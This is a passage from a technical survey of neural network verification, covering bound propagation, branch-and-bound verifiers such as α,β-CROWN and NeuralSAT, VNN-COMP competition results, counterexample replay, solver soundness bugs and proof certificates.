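The bound is 1 when α = 0 or α = 1, and 1/2 when α = 1/2, so a verifier can improve it by adjusting the slopes of all neurons together. But no slope brings this bound below 1/2, because the triangles allow x = 0, h₁ = 1/2 and h₂ = 0. The network cannot produce this combination, so proving the property requires a case split.

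Splitting only the first ReLU is enough to prove that w − x is at most 0. If the first ReLU is active, then h₁ = x and w − x = −h₂, which is at most 0. If it is inactive, then h₁ = 0 and w − x = −h₂ − x. The line with α = 1 gives h₂ ≥ −x, so w − x is again at most 0.

In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the substitution for each layer until only the inputs remain. It first needs the limits l and u for every hidden neuron, which it can calculate the same way by treating the neuron as an output. Errors accumulate from layer to layer. The triangle is widest at z = 0, where it allows h to be as large as −ul/(u − l). This maximum is 0.5 for limits of −1 and 1, but 6.25 for limits of −12.5 and 12.5.

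### Branch and bound on graphics processors

Combining such bounds with case splits is called branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of sub-problems, calculates a bound for each, and discards those where the bound proves the property. It divides the rest by fixing the phase of a ReLU or splitting the input region. Most verifiers also search for a counterexample directly, often by repeatedly moving an input in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation.

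The search still takes exponential time in the worst case. Its main advantage over CDCL(T) is that each sub-problem starts with useful bounds on every neuron, including those whose phases are undecided. Bound propagation is also mostly matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle many sub-problems at once. A simplex solver has to make its pivots one after another, because each depends on the result of the last.

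The leading program of this kind is α,β-CROWN. The α stands for the adjustable slopes, which it optimises by gradient ascent. The β refers to how it includes the phases fixed by earlier splits in the bounds. It can also add inequalities inferred from the branches of its search, somewhat as a CDCL engine learns clauses from conflicts. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), includes the developers' description of a newer step that removes parts of a sub-problem where no counterexample can exist. The developers say this step cut both the problem size and the running time by more than half on one family of control problems.

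For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN also uses mixed-integer programming. The limits l and u improve the encoding because they replace the constant M:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ z − l(1 − a), h ≤ ua

A mixed-integer solver usually begins by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating a from the last two inequalities then gives h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper side of the triangle. With a careless choice such as M = 1,000,000, the same step would allow h to be 500,000 when z is 0. Tight limits can therefore let the solver rule out many more cases before it branches.

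nnenum works in the other direction, from the inputs to the outputs. It pushes the whole input region through the network one layer at a time, as a set described by linear inequalities. When the boundary of a ReLU cuts through the set, nnenum can split it into two pieces, each with a fixed phase. It tries coarser approximations as well, to avoid unnecessary splits. This works well for networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, and does not require a GPU.

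### NeuralSAT keeps the SMT design

NeuralSAT is evidence that the CDCL(T) architecture can suit neural networks, despite the success of branch and bound. According to *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), NeuralSAT has clause learning, restarts and backtracking over several decisions at once, like Z3 and Yices, but its theory solver is specific to networks.

NeuralSAT gives each neuron a Boolean variable for its phase. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes NeuralSAT's search loop. The Boolean engine assigns some phases, and the theory solver uses linear programming and an approximation of the network to test whether a violation is still possible. If it is, the engine assigns more phases. Otherwise, NeuralSAT analyses the conflict, learns a clause and backtracks.

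Z3 follows almost the same steps, but NeuralSAT's theory solver has the complete network, so it can find a conflict while most phases are still open. This should make NeuralSAT's learned clauses shorter, although neither paper's description gives clause lengths.

The 2023 paper calls the prototype relatively unoptimised but already competitive with the best verifiers. Two years later, NeuralSAT came second in the neural network verification competition. This suggests that Z3 and Yices are limited more by their general theory solvers than by their Boolean search. However, NeuralSAT also uses a GPU and the commercial solver Gurobi, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the theory solver.

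### The competition results

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken place every year since 2020. Its organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost, and each team chooses between machines with and without a GPU. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. On each benchmark, which is a set of related queries, the best tool scores 100 and the other tools' scores are scaled accordingly.

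The main track of the 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. These are the results of the tools that also competed in 2025, together with two notable newcomers:

| Tool | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Queries solved in 2026 | Uses a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 3,164 | yes |
| Vibecheck | | 2 | 3,108 | yes |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 2,679 | yes |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 2,637 | yes |
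| NNV | 5 | 5 | 1,991 | partly |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | 1,776 | yes |
| SuperSimple | | 9 | 1,551 | no |
| nnenum | 6 | 11 | 1,378 | no |
| SobolBox | 7 | 12 | 559 | no |

Ladner and colleagues conclude, as Kaulen and colleagues did a year earlier, that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, which may have helped it a little. But Vibecheck, from a different university, solved nearly as many queries.

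NeuralSAT's drop to fourth place does not necessarily mean that its design has fallen behind. The competition reports list the same version of its code for both years. It also lost its entire score on one benchmark, a set of sentence classifiers, because 86 of its answers were penalised. Most of these were probably counterexamples that failed the organisers' check. If NeuralSAT had timed out on those queries instead, it would have finished about one point ahead of PyRAT.

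No team entered Z3 or Yices as the main engine of a verifier in either year, so the competition does not measure the gap directly. The ACAS Xu benchmark offers the closest comparison. Its 186 queries cover the ten properties from the Reluplex evaluation, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck solved all of them in 2026. Reluplex had taken ten days to produce its 166 answers, and Z3 had solved none of eight simpler queries on two of these networks, with a limit of four hours per query.

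Faster computers account for only some of this progress. nnenum solved 183 of the 186 queries without a GPU, although it did have 64 virtual processors. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier, searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation, but never makes a case split. It still solved nearly half of the queries, finding 38 of the 47 counterexamples and proving 54 of the 139 properties that hold.

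### Larger networks

The difference is greater on larger networks. The CIFAR-100 benchmark contains two image classifiers with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 inputs. α,β-CROWN proved 127 of 200 robustness properties on them and found counterexamples to 33 others, with a limit of 100 seconds per query. In the equivalence experiments of Eleftheriadis and colleagues, Z3 proved nothing about pairs of networks with different shapes when each network had more than about 450 parameters.

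Parameter counts exaggerate the difference somewhat. Local robustness queries involve small regions, in which many neurons keep a single phase. The CIFAR-100 networks were also trained with bound propagation, which makes networks easier to verify. The malware classifiers in another benchmark have between 102,000 and 1.5 million parameters, yet SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 queries without any splits. Conversely, a benchmark on the stability of a drone controller uses a network listed at only 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 queries, but no other tool solved more than nine.

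Dedicated verifiers also time out on some queries. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries about six image classifiers trained for verifiability, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. It timed out on 2,994 of them, or 5 percent overall, and on 14 percent of the queries about the network with the most timeouts.

In the main track of the 2026 competition, time limits ranged from 20 seconds per query for the sentence classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for the competition's largest network, which has 138 million parameters. The longest limits in the second track averaged an hour, on a benchmark with six queries. The rules normally restrict each benchmark to six hours. A user who can wait for days might therefore rank the tools differently, but the extra time is unlikely to help Z3 or Yices, since their failures on ACAS Xu occurred under a four-hour limit.

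### Where a general solver is still more convenient

Until recently, dedicated verifiers accepted only a narrow range of properties. In the competition's first format, VNN-LIB 1.0, the input region and the forbidden outputs were usually boxes or simple combinations of inequalities. Benchmark designers often had to change the network to fit:

- One benchmark compares a controller's output with a linear function of its input. The format could not express this, so the designers added connections that copy the inputs to the output layer.
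- A power-grid benchmark checks physical laws that contain sines and cosines. Its designers built these laws into the network as extra layers.
- A database index originally used several small networks, with the first one choosing which network to run next. Verifiers could not handle this choice, so the designers trained one larger network instead.

The last change is the most serious, because a proof about the replacement does not apply to the original index. In SMT-LIB, the choice between networks is an if-then-else expression, and the comparison with a linear function is one more inequality. The sines and cosines would also be a problem for Z3 and Yices.

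This advantage is shrinking. VNN-LIB 2.0 also allows non-linear conditions, and four of the six benchmarks in the second track of the 2026 competition exist only in this format. These four include a cruise-control problem with non-linear conditions and a test of whether ACAS Xu outputs rise or fall consistently with an input. α,β-CROWN got the top score on all six benchmarks. But only six of the 13 tools scored any points in this track, so support for complex properties is still uneven.

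General solvers keep a clearer advantage when the network is only part of a program. Their formulas can combine real numbers with integers, bit-vectors and arrays, so they can also describe the code that prepares the network's inputs and acts on its outputs. Competition verifiers read an ONNX file, which describes the network but not the surrounding program.

Z3 and Yices are also easy to install, and neither needs a GPU or a paid licence. α,β-CROWN requires Gurobi for some benchmarks, NNV and CORA require MATLAB, and PyRAT is closed-source, although academic researchers can use it for free. A short Z3 script may therefore be the quickest solution for a network with a few dozen neurons. For anything larger, SuperSimple is a better starting point than Z3, because it also needs no special hardware or licence and it solved 46 percent of the main track.

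Dedicated verifiers may also become easier to build. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. Bak had already developed another verifier, nnenum, so a team without his experience might not get the same result. Still, the example weakens the argument that using a general solver saves years of development.

### Current uses of Z3 and Yices

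In most of the remaining uses, the general solver handles a small or unusual part of the task, as in N³V. ESBMC is an exception because it can send Yices or Z3 a formula for the whole program.

SobolBox is the only entrant in the 2025 and 2026 competitions whose description mentions calling Z3, and it never gives Z3 the network. Z3 first reads the input limits from the VNN-LIB file. SobolBox then runs the network on thousands of evenly spread inputs and uses optimisation to look for extreme outputs. Finally, Z3 checks whether the observed range of outputs allows a violation. If it does not, SobolBox answers unsat, but this is not a proof, because an untried input could produce an output outside that range. The developer, Sarthak Das, describes these answers as unsound.

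Z3 probably serves as SobolBox's parser because it can read VNN-LIB 1.0 as ordinary SMT-LIB. This does not work for version 2.0, so SobolBox will need a different way to read its queries once the competition drops the old format.

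## What a sat, an unsat or a timeout establishes

SobolBox returns unsat when it finds no violation among its samples. Z3 and Yices return unsat only after ruling out every solution of the formula, so their unsat answers are meant to be proofs, but a user still has to trust the formula and the solver's code. A sat answer requires less trust because it comes with an input that anyone can test.

### Replaying a counterexample

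To replay a counterexample, a user runs the real network on it:

1. Read the values of the input variables from the solver's answer.
2. Convert them to the number format that the network uses, and check that they are still in the input region.
3. Run the network on the software and hardware that the finished product uses.
4. Check whether the output breaks the property.

The conversion in step 2 can turn a counterexample into an input that satisfies the property. Z3 and Yices return exact fractions. These are often on the boundary of a constraint, because simplex repairs a variable by setting it to the bound it violated. Suppose the property of the absolute-value network is that y stays below 0.7. The solver may return x = 7/10, where y is exactly 0.7. The nearest 32-bit floating-point number is about 0.69999999, which gives an output below 0.7. The solver's answer is still correct for real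 numbers.

In this case the next floating-point number up, about 0.70000005, does break the property, so a few neighbouring inputs are worth trying. One can also query for a larger violation, such as y ≥ 0.701. If the answer is sat, the new counterexample will probably still break the property after rounding. If it is unsat, every violation over the reals is smaller than 0.001.

When a replay fails by a wide margin, the encoding is probably wrong. For example, it may list the weights in the wrong order or leave out the input scaling. The user can compare the solver's values for each neuron with the network's own, layer by layer, to find where they first differ.

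A successful replay proves that the property fails, even if the solver or the encoding contains errors. The property itself may be too strict, as with property 2 of the ACAS Xu networks. The counterexample to property 8 was more serious because it confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the original lookup table that had also appeared in simulations. Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it.

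The neural network verification competition also relies on replay. When tools disagree, any tool that claims a violation must supply a valid counterexample, according to Ladner and colleagues. The organisers recalculate the outputs with onnxruntime, a standard program for running ONNX networks. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) explains that they ignore the outputs the tools report because several tools had supplied wrong ones or none.

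### Checking the encoding behind an unsat answer

No single run of the network can confirm an unsat answer, but two quick tests can catch many encoding errors:

- **Remove the negated property and run the solver again.** The answer should be sat, because every input in the region gives a solution. If it is unsat, the formula contradicts itself, and any property would appear to be proved.
- **Fix the inputs to known test points.** The solver should find the same outputs as the network, apart from small rounding differences. This test can also reveal a constant M that is too small.

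Running both Z3 and Yices gives some protection against a bug in one of them, but not against a wrong encoding, since both solvers receive the same formula.

### Rounding errors inside verifiers

Z3 and Yices compute with exact fractions, which is a good reason to trust their unsat answers. Simplex rules out a case when the constraints add up to something impossible, such as 0 ≤ −0.000001. If a solver rounds its numbers, the true right-hand side might be slightly positive, and the case it discards might contain a counterexample.

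Reluplex uses floating-point numbers with a safeguard. After every 5,000 pivots, it recalculates the basic variables from the original equations and adds up the differences from their current values. If the total exceeds 10⁻⁶, it rebuilds the tableau from the original equations with a short series of pivots. Most experiments needed no more than two rebuilds.

Katz and colleagues state that this safeguard increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness. One reason is probably that it corrects the tableau but not the bounds that Reluplex has already derived from it. A bound that rounding made slightly too tight could exclude a real counterexample.

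Wrong results have occurred in practice. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, cite earlier reports of occasional errors by Reluplex and by MIPVerify, a verifier that uses Gurobi. They then searched for errors in MIPVerify systematically:

1. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove the network robust around it.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the point in the permitted region where the network came closest to changing its answer.
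3. They made tiny random changes to that point, keeping those that brought the network closer to a misclassification.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 64 images, with five ways of running the network on each. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an input that contradicted a robustness result from MIPVerify. The method worked best on a fast type of convolution with larger rounding errors, where it succeeded half the time.

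These failures involve both rounding in the verifier and rounding in the network's calculations, so an exact solver would probably not have prevented them all. The solver's results would hold only for a network that also computes exactly, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that does.

CROWN, a less precise, incomplete verifier, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones, so it gave no false proofs for those. Its loose bounds acted as a safety margin, but they do not guarantee correct proofs. Jia and Rinard also built a network with specially chosen weights for which CROWN gave a wrong proof.

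In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of floating-point operations, and used them to mislead verifiers. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. An exact solver that treats the network as a function on real numbers would have the same weakness. This matters most when the network comes from someone who may want to deceive the verifier.

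### Wrong answers in the verification competition

The competition reports also record errors, but their totals combine incorrect results with missing counterexamples. SobolBox had the highest total in 2025, with 437, according to Kaulen and colleagues.

In 2023, the verifier NNV received 41 penalties on the YOLO benchmark and solved none of its queries. The penalties were probably for unsupported claims of a violation rather than for false proofs. An unsat answer counts as wrong only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample, and no tool found one on this benchmark.

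The same rule means that a false proof can go unnoticed if the counterexample is hard to find. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this by training 26 networks to contain 206 planted counterexamples that the usual attacks are meant to miss. A verifier that returns unsat on a query with a planted counterexample is wrong.

### Soundness bugs in SMT solvers

Exact arithmetic does not protect against programming errors. Researchers look for these in SMT solvers by fuzzing, which means running the solvers on many automatically generated inputs. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) describes tests of Z3 and CVC4 from September 2019 to September 2020 with OpFuzz, a fuzzer that generates new formulas by replacing operators in existing ones.

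The developers of Z3 and CVC4 confirmed 819 separate bugs, including 184 soundness bugs, which can lead to wrong answers. Z3 had 157 of the soundness bugs and CVC4 had 27. The bugs affected most of the SMT-LIB logics, including linear arithmetic, bit-vectors and floating-point numbers. More than half of the 819 occurred with default settings.

These numbers are large but hard to translate into a risk for network queries. Fuzzers produce strange formulas, while a ReLU network uses only a few basic operations, which the solvers' developers have probably tested heavily. Z3 has also changed a great deal since 2020. A false sat answer does less harm than a false unsat, because replaying the solver's assignment would expose it.

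That study did not run OpFuzz on Yices, so these numbers do not show which solver is more reliable. *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2020) reports 29 previously unknown critical bugs in seven mature solvers.

### Proof certificates

A solver can also justify an unsat answer with a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added this feature to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). They knew of no other network verifier that had it at the time.

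The proof is a tree that follows Marabou's search. Each branching point is a case split, and each leaf is a case that Marabou has ruled out. For each leaf, Marabou normally records one multiplier for each equation. The weighted sum of the equations is an equation that cannot hold within the variables' bounds, a contradiction like the one a weighted sum gives in a simplex conflict in Z3 or Yices. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the linear constraints have no solution.

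Suppose the query asks whether the absolute-value network can output 1.1 or more for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. In the leaf where the first ReLU is active and the second is inactive, the equations are:

- x − z₁ = 0
- −x − z₂ = 0
- h₁ + h₂ − y = 0
- z₁ − h₁ = 0 (the first ReLU is active)

The multipliers 1, 0, 1 and 1 give x + h₂ − y = 0. But x ≤ 1, h₂ = 0 and y ≥ 1.1, so the left side is at most −0.1 and the equation cannot hold. A tree that splits on both ReLUs has similar records for the other three phase combinations.

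Marabou also derives bounds directly from ReLUs. For example, if h is at most 5, its weighted sum z is also at most 5. Some of these bounds do not follow from the equations alone, so Marabou records them as lemmas, with the rule it used to derive them.

The checker compares the root of the tree with the original query, makes sure every split covers both phases, and checks each lemma and leaf. It uses no division, which reduces rounding problems, although additions and multiplications can still cause them.

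Isac and colleagues tested this on 113 ACAS Xu queries for which Marabou had returned unsat. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, 77 of which failed the check. The SMT solver cvc5 then showed that all 77 were unsatisfiable, in less than 20 seconds each. General SMT solvers may therefore help repair gaps in a proof, even when the whole network is too hard for them.

Recording the proofs increased Marabou's running time by an average of 5.7 percent, and checking them was usually much faster than solving the query. But the researchers had switched off several of Marabou's methods for deriving bounds because these could not yet produce proofs, so the slowdown compared with the full version may be larger. The proofs also don't cover Marabou's preprocessing, so an error there could go undetected.

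### Exact checking and proof size

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that a proof is only as trustworthy as its checker. A small checker is much easier to verify than a whole solver. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the first certified checker for neural network proofs, which checks proofs produced by Marabou.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing the multipliers as fractions and checking them in exact arithmetic. The solver could then search using fast floating-point arithmetic, because the check would fail if its reasoning contained an error. This would combine much of the speed of a dedicated verifier with the exact arithmetic that makes Z3 and Yices trustworthy.

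The size of the proofs is a larger obstacle. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that it depends heavily on the number of case splits. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) measured an average of about 302,000 lists of multipliers per ACAS Xu proof. With about 600 equations per network, a proof could contain up to 180 million numbers.

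They reduced the size by working backwards from each leaf and deleting every lemma that the proof does not need. A second step also removes lemmas that a leaf can do without. In the example above, the left side is at most −0.1, so a slightly weaker bound would still give a contradiction. These are the results for 180 ACAS Xu queries, with limits of five hours and 16 GB of memory:

| Method | Unsat answers | Timeouts | Out of memory | Average proof size | Average checking time |
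|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original proofs | 82 | 0 | 57 | 302,021 | 66 s |
| Unused lemmas removed | 107 | 29 | 0 | 59,231 | 9 s |
| Both steps | 104 | 21 | 11 | 52,890 | 8 s |

The averages cover only the queries that every method solved. The first step produced most of the reduction and raised the average solving time by 13 percent. The second step made the proofs slightly smaller but lowered the number of queries solved.

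On an MNIST network with seven layers of 250 ReLUs, solving a query took 21 minutes on average and checking the original proof took 27. Applying the two steps together cut checking to about four minutes but increased solving to 26.

Proofs may also help during the search. *PICID* (2025) uses them to learn clauses from conflicts. The competition does not yet require proofs for unsat answers, but Kaulen and colleagues call this a long-term goal.

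Z3 can print a proof after an unsat answer if the user sets the option `produce-proofs` before stating the formula. Yices could not yet do this in 2014. The safest assumption is that Yices still cannot, unless the documentation for the installed version describes proof output.

### What to report after a timeout

A timeout, an *unknown* result or a run that exhausts memory establishes nothing about the network. A later verifier may still settle the query, as happened with property 7 of the ACAS Xu networks.

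Easier queries can still give a useful partial result. For local robustness, a user can report the largest distance proved safe and the smallest distance with a known counterexample.

The times that Katz and colleagues published for one ACAS Xu input show how a time limit affects such a report. Reluplex proved robustness at all five distances:

| Distance | Time |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 s |
| 0.025 | 221 s |
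| 0.05 | 1,331 s |
| 0.075 | 4,344 s |
| 0.1 | 14,560 s |

With a one-hour limit per query, the last two runs would have timed out, and the correct report would be "robust up to at least 0.05, with no counterexample known". Calling 0.05 the limit of the network's robustness would be wrong, because the network is robust to at least twice that distance.

When some queries in a set time out, the results give only a range for how often the property holds. In the proof-size experiment, the version that removed unused lemmas returned 107 unsat answers, 44 sat answers and 29 timeouts. If those answers are correct, the property holds in at least 107 and at most 136 of the 180 cases, or 59 to 76 percent. Leaving out the timeouts would give a single rate of 71 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere in that range.

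A user can also split a single query into several. If the user divides the input region into eight equal boxes, and the solver proves the property on seven and times out on the last, the property holds on seven eighths of the region and only the last box needs more work. Likewise, if the user checks a digit classifier with one query per wrong digit and eight of the nine return unsat, the classifier can misclassify inputs in that region only as the remaining digit.
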